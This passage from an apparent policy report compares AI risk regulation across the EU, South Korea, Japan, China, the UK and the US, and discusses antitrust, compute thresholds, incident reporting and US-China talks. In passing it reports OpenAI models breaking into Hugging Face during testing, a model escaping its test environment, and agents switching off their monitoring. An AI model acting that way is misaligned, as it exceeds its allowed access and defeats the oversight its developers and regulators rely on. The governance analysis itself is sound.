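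Chatbot subscribers brought an antitrust claim on 18 September 2026, alleging that AI company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They will need more than similar speeches, because in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. If they succeed, they can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $20 each, for example, the companies would owe $600 million. An American developer could therefore risk far more money by coordinating on safety than by breaking its own safety framework in California.

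Within two months, plaintiffs had sued the same four companies both for supporting a slowdown and for failing to stop. The two cases are legally compatible because a court can order a company to do something it could not lawfully agree with its rivals to do.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman has said that safety work does not have to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business group and its panel was not representative, but the position is sensible. A broad exemption could shelter agreements on prices or on keeping out new competitors, while guidance could clarify that companies may share incident reports and test methods.

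Antitrust guidance would probably not be enough to protect companies that agree to a joint pause with penalties for leaving. They would be much safer legally if a government imposed the pause. Competitors can lobby for such a rule together, since American law generally protects joint appeals to government. Antitrust law thus gives companies that sincerely want a slowdown another reason to ask for binding rules.

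## What "risk-based" policy means in different countries

In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the European Union, South Korea and Japan put "building respective risk-based policies across our countries" on a shared agenda, but their binding rules for AI companies are very different.

### The Bletchley clause

In the official text from the UK government, countries promise to collaborate on risk-based policies where they see fit, and accept that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances" and on each country's laws. The same clause says the policies should include measures such as more openness from developers, ways to measure and test models, and technical expertise within government, but it sets no minimum for any of these. An earlier passage suggests that countries could sort AI risks into categories according to their own circumstances.

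This wording made it easy for everyone to sign. The word "respective" leaves each government to write its own policy, and the second half of the clause allows those policies to differ. If one country bans a model, another requires a report on it, and a third publishes advice that the developer can ignore, all three have complied with the clause. A government can also drop its strictest rule without violating the clause, as the US did in January 2025 when President Trump rescinded Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

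The negotiators could hardly have agreed on anything firmer. In November 2023 the EU was weeks away from a deal on a detailed AI law, the British government had decided against a new law, and China already had binding rules on generative AI that included political requirements. A common rule would have forced at least one of them to change its policy. The clause allowed China, the US and the EU to accept one text about catastrophic risk, but the text had to leave out any rule about it.

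### Four meanings of "risk-based"

A *risk-based policy* is regulation that imposes stricter duties on systems or uses assigned a higher risk. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) puts this as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules". Governments disagree about how to tell high risk from low, and they use at least four methods.

| Basis for the duties | Question that decides them | Example | What it tends to miss |
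|---|---|---|---|
| Use | What will people do with the system? | The EU's high-risk class | Dangers that arise before anyone has chosen a use |
| Capability or training compute | How powerful is the model? | The EU's systemic-risk class, California's SB 53 | Simple systems that make important decisions |
| Sector | Which regulator already covers this activity? | The UK | Models that belong to no particular sector |
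| Voluntary guidance | What does the organisation itself consider risky? | Japan's business guidelines | Organisations that ignore the guidance |

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows why the choice matters. The models were being tested and had no customers, so a law based only on how AI is used would not have applied to them. But one based only on computing power would not cover a program that runs on a laptop and rejects half of a company's job applicants.

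Lawyers also use "risk-based" for different traditions of regulation, and *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) identifies at least four. American agencies developed a heavily quantitative version between the 1960s and 1980s. US environmental law uses risk assessment as a form of democratic oversight. A British version directs regulators' limited staff and enforcement towards the largest risks. The fourth is companies' internal risk management, as in the voluntary framework from the US standards agency, NIST. Two ministers could therefore both promise a "risk-based" law when one means public oversight and the other means internal checks by companies.

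### The European Union

The EU's AI Act combines duties based on use with duties based on capability. For uses, the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026.
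- **High risk.** This covers uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit and controlling critical infrastructure. Providers may sell these systems if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management and testing.
- **Limited risk.** The main duty is transparency, for example telling people that they are talking to a machine.
- **Minimal or no risk.** The act adds no duties for these systems, which are the majority.

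Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models while negotiating the EU's AI Act. *Article 51* puts a model in the *systemic risk* class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models in this class must assess and reduce severe risks, and most do so by following the Code of Practice.

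In July 2026 the EU delayed many of the AI Act's rules that depend on how AI is used. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces its text. The main high-risk rules would otherwise have started six days later. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

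One reason for the delay was that companies had no technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly allowed more time without fixing this.

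The rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added to the act late, were not postponed, so the Commission can now enforce them, while most of the original high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Commission has started gently, and its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool of choice, with formal powers in reserve.

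### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's law but is much lighter. It defines *high-impact AI* as systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as health care, energy, lending and hiring. Their providers must manage the risks, explain results as far as they can, arrange human oversight and keep records. The act sets separate safety duties for the most powerful systems, which the implementing decree defines by a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and other conditions. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

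Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no risk classes or fines. It set up a government headquarters under the prime minister to plan AI policy, and companies are expected to cooperate. If someone uses AI in a way that violates people's rights, the government can investigate and give guidance or advice. Voluntary guidelines for business contain more detailed recommendations, including that companies match precautions to the level of risk. Japan regulates AI mainly through existing laws on privacy, copyright and product safety, which still apply.

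China has stricter controls before release, though they mostly concern other dangers. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), the Interim Measures of August 2023 cover generative AI services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate and is adequately reliable. A recommended national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into test criteria across 31 categories of risk.

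China's AI Safety Governance Framework is the document closest to the Bletchley agenda. A standards committee and the national cyber emergency centre first published it in 2024 and updated it in September 2025. It grades risks by how people use a system, at what scale, and how intelligent the system is. It also discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, but it isn't binding. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's binding rules mainly address content and security and do less to prevent catastrophes. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers maintain safety frameworks.

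China's leaders do take such dangers seriously, at least on paper. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised to test models before release and throughout their use. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

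### The United Kingdom and the United States

The UK has no general AI law. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. It left existing regulators to apply them, so the medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This makes sense for medical devices, whose regulator already knows what can go wrong, but frontier models have no regulator of their own. AISI tests them by agreement with their developers. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but the party introduced no bill to do this in its first eighteen months in government.

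US federal policy has changed the most since Bletchley. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, an early attempt to adjust a compute threshold to a particular danger. Both binding requirements ended with the order, but Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House were never formally undone.

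US federal policy now consists mostly of NIST's voluntary framework, older laws, and rules for the government's own use of AI. Under an April 2025 White House memorandum, agencies must take extra care with "high-impact" systems, including those that affect people's rights. But the government can still act harshly in a particular case, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models without having published a threshold for doing so.

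### A hiring tool in six systems

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs, scores applicants and sends the best five to a recruiter, who can overrule it. This is how the tool would fare in December 2026.

| Place | Legal class | Main duties now |
|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk | None of the high-risk duties until December 2027; data protection and equality law |
| South Korea | High-impact, if it affects applicants significantly | Manage risks, explain results, provide human oversight, keep records |
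| China | Automated decision based on personal data | Assess the impact beforehand, treat applicants fairly, explain significant decisions |
| Japan | None | Voluntary guidelines; privacy and employment law |
| UK | None | Equality and data protection law |
| US (federal) | None for private employers | Laws against discrimination |

The EU has the most detailed rules for this tool, but they are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of official examples, describes almost the same software and classes it as high-risk, because its scores are a primary input even if a recruiter makes the final decision. A program that only arranges CVs in a searchable database is exempt, and one that helps applicants improve their own CVs is not in the high-risk class at all. If the software also tried to read applicants' emotions in video interviews, it would probably already be illegal.

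Older laws can be effective even in countries with no special risk class for AI hiring tools. In 2024 the UK's data protection regulator audited companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics, and it made almost 300 recommendations. In the US, a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, sued the software company Workday for discrimination. A federal judge let the case proceed and in 2025 allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age discrimination claim. A lawsuit begins after people have lost opportunities, whereas the EU's approach is meant to find such problems before anyone applies for a job.

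### A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second example is a general-purpose model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data. The usual estimate of its training compute is 6 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times the EU's threshold and less than a third of California's.

| Place | Trigger | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
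| California | More than 10²⁶ | Outside the law's framework duties |
| New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Outside the law's framework duties |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶, with other conditions | No special safety duties |
| US (federal) | None since January 2025 | No special duties |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | Registration and a security assessment, whatever the compute |
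| Japan, UK | None | No special duties |

In the EU, a developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, according to *Recital 112*, Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant passage of the act. With 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would last about 87 days. Developers plan runs of that size well in advance, so the notice could be due before training starts.

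The developer can then contest the classification, but according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it would have to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk. The EU thus uses compute for the initial classification and decides challenges based on capabilities. In California, the law's framework duties don't apply to the same developer, so it has nothing to contest.

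Neither threshold is obviously right. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model when EU legislators chose their threshold in 2023. A model trained with that much computing is now far from the frontier. But better methods also let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a developer could match last year's 10²⁶ model with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. California would then regulate last year's model but not the new one, even though they are almost equally capable.

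The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls the EU's figure an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The direction of adjustment is less clear. A government should lower the threshold as methods improve if it wants to catch a fixed level of danger, but raise it as the leading models grow if it wants to regulate only those models. The consolidated law of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, so the EU has not yet had to choose between these aims.

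### Who decides what is acceptable

All these laws need someone to decide how much risk is too much, and critics object that the term "risk-based" makes this decision sound like a measurement. Kaminski writes that risk regulation can "cloak what are really policy decisions as technical decisions". The AI Act defines risk in technical terms, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But its *Article 9*, which sets out the risk management duties for high-risk systems, requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It gives no figure, and the provider makes the first judgement.

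Ebers lists four possible aims for a regulator, taken from the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese. A hypothetical case shows how much they differ. A safeguard costs $50 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, so it prevents an expected loss of $10 million a year.

| Aim | What the regulator would do |
|---|---|
| Eliminate all risk | Ban the system, since 1% is still too much |
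| Reduce risk to an acceptable level | Require the safeguard if the limit is 1%, but not if it is 2% |
| Reduce risk until the cost becomes unbearable | Require the safeguard if the company can afford it |
| Balance risk against cost | Not require it, unless it will last more than five years |

All four regulators agree on every number but reach different decisions because they disagree about how much safety is worth. Better measurement would not resolve that disagreement.

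A reasonableness test is one possible way to limit the provider's discretion. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* welcomed amendments from the European Parliament that tied risk management and acceptability more clearly to what is reasonable. Courts have long applied that test in accident cases. It still requires a value judgement, but a judge would review that judgement in public.

Adding up harm can also hide who suffers it. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply for jobs, 500 of whom have a disability. One hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 applicants, spread evenly, so about ten of them are disabled. Another wrongly rejects only 100, but all of them are disabled. The second tool makes half as many mistakes, yet it wrongly rejects a fifth of the disabled applicants. A regulator who compared only the totals would miss this. Kaminski warns that risk regulation tends to overlook marginalised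 people and harms that are hard to quantify.

### Catastrophes and unknown risks

Rare disasters are even harder to score. Ebers distinguishes risks, whose probability and effects people can estimate, from uncertainties, which they know about but cannot quantify. There are also dangers that nobody has thought of. Much of what worries Bengio and other critics of the international agreements is uncertain in Ebers's sense.

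If experts put the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe anywhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100, the expected loss is between $100 million and $10 billion a year. A rule that duties should grow with risk is of little use to a regulator when the estimates differ by a factor of 100. Experience does not narrow the range much either. Three years have passed since Bletchley without an AI catastrophe, but even if the chance had been 30% a year, the chance of avoiding one for three years would have been about one in three.

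Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks", and to evaluate others that emerge once people are using the system. Evaluating risks after release is sensible for a hiring tool, whose early mistakes are serious but limited, but it would be a poor way to learn that a model can escape human control. The act's rules for models with systemic risk suit that danger better because they apply even if no one has calculated its probability.

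Ebers considers the category of general-purpose models a flaw, because he thinks a true risk-based law regulates applications and stays neutral about technology. He has a point about compute, which measures how a developer made a model but is a poor guide to what people will do with it. But a frontier model can cause harm before it has any application, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A law that classified only applications would miss some of the most serious dangers from these models.

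Kaminski, writing about the draft EU act, also objects that risk regulation usually assumes people will adopt a technology and tries to fix it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it at all. This criticism partly applies to Article 9, which covers only risks that better design or information could reasonably reduce, but not to the EU's nine bans. It applies more clearly to California's law, which never requires a company to stop.

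Her alternatives include conditional licensing, liability and design mandates. Under licensing, a developer would have to justify a system before releasing it, much as Bengio and his co-authors proposed. Liability would compensate injured people, which risk regulation typically doesn't do, and companies would learn from each successful claim what can go wrong. But a company can't pay more in damages than it has, and the same is true of fines. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

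### Rights, benefits and the cost of uniform rules

Ebers and Kaminski both criticise risk-based laws but want to change them in nearly opposite directions. Ebers supports the approach and thinks the AI Act does not follow it closely enough. He complains that the act lacks a proper analysis of benefits, relies too little on evidence, and mostly classifies systems from the top down rather than case by case. He argues that this results in too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, supported his research, although he states that the views are his own.

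Ebers's point about benefits is reasonable for many systems. A medical tool that makes occasional mistakes may still save lives, and a regulator who counted only the mistakes would keep it from patients. But weighing benefits against harms could also justify violating someone's rights. If a hiring tool saves employers €10 million a year and unfairly excludes 50 people, a regulator using only this method might approve it. Laws against discrimination exist partly to prevent that trade-off. Ebers accepts that some harms are hard to quantify and that rules based on rights may then be more suitable.

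The best argument for risk-based policy is *proportionality*, the principle that rules should burden people no more than their purpose requires. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, 20 of which are dangerous, and a thorough assessment of each system costs €200,000. Assessing all of them would cost €200 million. If regulators can pick out 50 systems that include 18 of the dangerous ones, they spend €10 million and miss two. That saves €190 million, which is worthwhile unless the two missed systems would together cause more than that in preventable harm.

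For hiring tools, the savings from light rules usually outweigh the harm from missing a dangerous product, and a uniform rule would mostly burden small companies with harmless products. For models that could help someone start a pandemic, the harm from missing even one could far exceed the savings. Strict rules for frontier models are also cheap in total because so few companies make them. Assessing 15 such models at €10 million each would cost €150 million, which is little compared with the cost of training them. Proportionality therefore supports light rules for most AI and strict, fairly uniform rules for frontier models.

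There are good reasons for some differences between countries. Japan may reasonably worry more than the EU about adopting AI too slowly, and South Korea can learn from Europe's trouble with standards before it tightens its own law. If either country is too lenient about AI hiring tools, it mostly harms its own job applicants, who can vote for a stricter government. But a frontier model that escapes its developer's control could harm people in countries that had no say in the rules. The Bletchley Declaration describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature", but its clause on risk-based policies lets countries' approaches differ according to national circumstances even for those risks.

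## Whether national policies can be coordinated

If a developer trains a model in a country with no testing rules and publishes the weights, anyone can download them. A stricter country can ban its own companies from using the model, but the ban does little to stop a criminal abroad from using it to attack the country's hospitals.

Developers can also choose where to work, although it is unclear how often safety rules would make them move. Training a frontier model requires chips, electricity and specialised staff, which are hard to find together. A company that left the EU would also still have to comply with the EU's AI Act if it sold there. But a company can influence a law just by threatening to leave, and legislators can't easily tell whether the threat is a bluff. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might pull out of the EU if it could not comply with the act, and took this back within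 days.

### Coordination and cooperation

Governments have a *coordination* problem when they all gain from doing something the same way and none gains by deviating afterwards. For example, they may argue about whose form to use for incident reports, but once most have adopted one, a country that designs a different form only makes its own work harder.

Countries have a *cooperation* problem when all would be better off if everyone were strict, but each gains by being laxer than the rest. The political scientist Arthur Stein drew much the same distinction between coordination and cooperation in 1982, though he called the second "collaboration".

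Suppose two countries both have strict rules for frontier AI. If one relaxes its rules, it attracts $3 billion of investment from the other, but its riskier models add $4 billion of expected damage, which the two countries share equally. If both relax their rules, no investment moves and each bears $4 billion of expected damage. The table shows the first country's gain or loss in billions of dollars, compared with the case where both keep strict rules.

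| First country | Second country strict | Second country lax |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | −5 |
| Lax | +1 | −4 |

Each country does better by being lax, whatever the other does, so both end up at −4 when they could have had 0. The incentive to be lax is stronger when more countries share the damage. If 20 countries share it equally, a country that relaxes its rules gains $3 billion and bears only $0.2 billion of the damage it causes.

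Governments face both problems in AI policy, sometimes within a single task.

| Task | Mainly which problem | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on terms and a form for incident reports | Coordination | Nobody gains from an incompatible form |
| Agreeing on how to run a test | Coordination | Comparable results help everyone |
| Sharing what the incident reports contain | Both | Everyone wants the others' reports, but may prefer to hide its own |
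| Accepting another country's tests | Both | It saves work, but a country can attract developers with easy tests |
| Setting the greatest acceptable risk | Cooperation | A laxer limit attracts developers |
| Pausing development | Cooperation | Whoever continues may gain a lead |

Countries have made more progress on shared language than on shared rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares jurisdictions with significant AI activity other than the US and China. Almost all cover the same four functions in similar terms and draw on the same few international texts, but they differ in nearly everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea set a numerical threshold for a property of the model itself, and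 their thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

The summits may have helped countries coordinate their vocabulary, but two countries can use the same words and still disagree about whether a particular model is covered.

### Technical standards and joint tests

A *technical standard* is a published specification that companies and regulators in different countries can use. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies published in December 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how to assign responsibility and review risks, and auditors can certify a company against it. American and Chinese experts take part in the committee that wrote it, which is one of the few places where the two countries work on AI rules together.

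The standard specifies a management process and lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Two developers could both be certified even if one accepts a hundred times more risk than the other. This is probably one reason rivals could agree on the standard.

Trade law can give international standards more force. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members generally have to base their product regulations on any relevant international standards. But the agreement covers goods, so it may not apply to a model that people use over the internet. It also lets governments depart from a standard that would not achieve their regulatory aims.

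Governments have tried to make test results comparable through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its founding members came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, but not China.

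Differences in how institutes test models can make their results hard to compare. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a cyberattack each time it tries. An institute that gives it one attempt will report a 10% success rate, while one that gives it ten attempts and counts any success will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a government that reads only the figures might think the institutes had tested different models.

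In the network's first exercise, institutes all tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. A second exercise covered two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and automated graders made enough mistakes that people had to check their work. The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, which might leak private data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

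These results are useful, particularly for countries whose languages developers tend to neglect. But the exercises covered how to test models, and the institutes did not agree on what score should keep a model off the market. Even though Britain's AISI can now tell a foreign institute exactly how it tested a model, their governments could still make opposite decisions about it.

### Company reports and incident reports

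The G7, a group of seven large democracies that works with the EU, began its own AI talks in Hiroshima in 2023. The talks led to a voluntary code of conduct that lists eleven actions for developers, such as testing for risks before release and reporting on a model's limits. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer the same questions on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers.

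Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, a large group of Japanese companies and a private school. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part. The common questions make it easier to find and compare answers, which addresses one complaint about company safety frameworks. However, the OECD does not audit the answers, and they are mostly free text, so one company can write that it tests "extensively" where another gives its method and results.

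Incident reporting is harder to coordinate because companies have to describe what went wrong. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory. A common form matters most for rare problems. If ten countries each see three cases of an agent switching off its monitoring, each country may dismiss its own cases as odd accidents, but 30 cases in one database would look like a pattern.

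Governments have still adopted different reporting deadlines and definitions of an incident. A shared reporting form cannot help when a company does not have to report an incident. For example, California's law did not require a report of the break-in at Hugging Face.

Sharing the contents of incident reports is a cooperation problem because each government would like to read the others' reports and publish few of its own. A report on how a model got out of its test environment could help a hostile government do the same thing, and it could embarrass the country where it happened. Aviation authorities largely overcame this problem by agreeing that the main purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. AI companies have no such assurance, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI will not make them more open.

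### Accepting another country's tests

*Mutual recognition* means that one country accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own. A developer that would otherwise face similar tests in five countries, each costing $3 million and taking three weeks, could save $12 million and up to 12 weeks.

Recognising other countries' tests also removes some protection. Suppose each country's institute has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in a model. If five institutes tested the model independently, all five would miss the flaw only once in 100,000 cases. If four of them rely on the fifth, the chance rises to 10%, or to 30% if the developer picks an institute that misses 30% of flaws. The 1-in-100,000 figure is too optimistic, because real institutes use similar methods and so miss similar flaws. But countries that recognise one another's tests still have to care about the weakest institute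 in the group.

Coordination can take a long time even when both sides already understand the subject well, as they did with drug factory inspections. The EU and the US signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that included these inspections, but that part did not work as planned. They revised it in 2017, and American officials then assessed the inspectors of each EU country before relying on them. The process for human medicines was complete in 2019, 21 years after the first agreement.

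The EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU. For frontier models, the closest equivalent so far is joint testing. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Neither government could block the models based on the results, so neither had to accept the other's findings.

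### Rules that follow the market

A large market can spread its rules without any agreement. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the *Brussels effect*. A foreign company adopts EU rules to keep its European customers, then applies them everywhere because running two versions is too much trouble.

Whether a European AI rule benefits people elsewhere depends on what it requires. A developer usually trains one large model for the whole world, so a European requirement to assess it during training benefits everyone. But the developer can easily add a filter or a warning label only for European users, or release a product later in Europe. Most leading American developers signed the EU's Code of Practice, although xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and it had already withheld some models from Europe in 2024.

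Companies are also more likely to comply with a rule that covers a larger market. Suppose changing a model for everyone would cost a company $3 billion a year. It would leave a country where it earns $1 billion a year rather than make the change. If eight such countries adopted the same rule, it would stand to lose $8 billion a year and would probably comply. This is the best practical reason for smaller countries to act together. But it works only on companies that want to sell in those countries, not on a developer that keeps a model for its own use elsewhere.

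*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more deliberate version, the certification plan that Scholefield and colleagues describe. Before certifying a state, an international organisation would check that the state's laws contain the common standards and that the state enforces them. Certified states would refuse imports made with AI in uncertified states, and might also stop selling those states specialised chips.

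The organisation would inspect national regulators, which would oversee the companies themselves. This would protect commercial secrets and require fewer international inspectors. Aviation works in a similar way: a UN agency audits how well each state oversees safety, and other states can restrict flights from states that fail.

The proposal would turn a cooperation problem into something closer to a coordination problem. In the earlier example, a country gained $1 billion by relaxing its rules. If losing its certificate cost it $2 billion in trade, it would do better to stay strict as long as the other country did. It would be hard to get enough large economies to join first, because a country excluded from a small group would lose little trade. The proposed organisation does not exist and would not cover military AI. It would also be hard to identify which imports were made with AI when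 companies use AI for nearly everything.

### The American position

The US endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 at the same summit where its delegation rejected any international authority over AI. The two positions are compatible because the declaration gives nobody any authority. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said rules must be local, and criticised international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

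The speech was more open to regulation than its best-known line suggests. Kratsios said the public would trust AI only if policies safeguard the public interest, and that companies need clear regulation. But he preferred rules for particular uses and sectors, which would leave out most of what the EU and California require of frontier developers. He also announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents. The US therefore seems willing to coordinate on technical matters, especially where American companies write the first draft, but unwilling to accept agreements that would limit what it can do.

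That leaves room for the common formats and test methods described above, but very little for shared limits on risk, at least under this administration.

### What the US and China put in writing

China's public position is friendlier to international institutions. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, and it generally wants the UN to have a central role. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi Jinping urging safeguards at the White House in September while Donald Trump resisted curbs. But China gives up little by supporting a slow UN process, and a general limit on the most advanced models would bind the leading American developers first.

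China and the US agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a report from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. Sources differ on when the dialogue began. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, places the first session within the September trade talks. According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the presidents' meeting on 24 September launched the dialogue. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 11 November that the two countries had launched a new dialogue.

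Both governments published written accounts of the September results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue, a further exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Berkowitz (2026) summarises the White House's similar account in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the American text, the two sides also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

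The channel is a good example of coordination. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in the other, both governments would want to know quickly whether it was an attack or an accident. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Until those questions are settled, a government could stay silent about an incident without breaking the agreement.

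Much less seems to have been put in writing at the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the following day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chooses its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

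China's account does not settle which is right. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces a report from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi calls in general terms for AI to remain under human control, but the report mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

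| Subject | In writing | Not in writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments, September | What it should produce |
| Incident channel | Both governments, September | Which incidents count, and what each side must disclose |
| Talks between the militaries in a crisis | An intention to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible" | The terms of the memorandum |
| Human control of AI generally | Xi's position, in the Chinese account | Any shared definition of control |
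| Humans in military decisions | Nothing in the Chinese account | Bessent's two descriptions |

The 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was firmer in this respect because the White House put it in a written statement, as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) records. But little cooperation followed until 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. In February 2026, the United States and China also declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the Chinese delegate still promoted China's concept of "human-centered" military AI.

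The September summit brought no major breakthroughs, but it set up regular contact between officials. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that this contact could make the relationship more durable. That seems reasonable, since officials who have never spoken will not handle an emergency well. But the AI talks grew out of trade talks and could easily fail if those do. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the strains on the relationship.

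### Countries that cannot test for themselves

Most governments have no team that can examine a frontier model. Kenya was the only African country among the testing network's founding members, and none were from Latin America. A trial like the one on novices in a biology laboratory takes thousands of hours of supervised work, and testers need the developer's permission to switch off a model's safeguards.

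Under mutual recognition, Britain and Japan could rely on their institutes to check each other's work. A country with no institute would have to trust a foreign government, possibly the one that hosts the developer.

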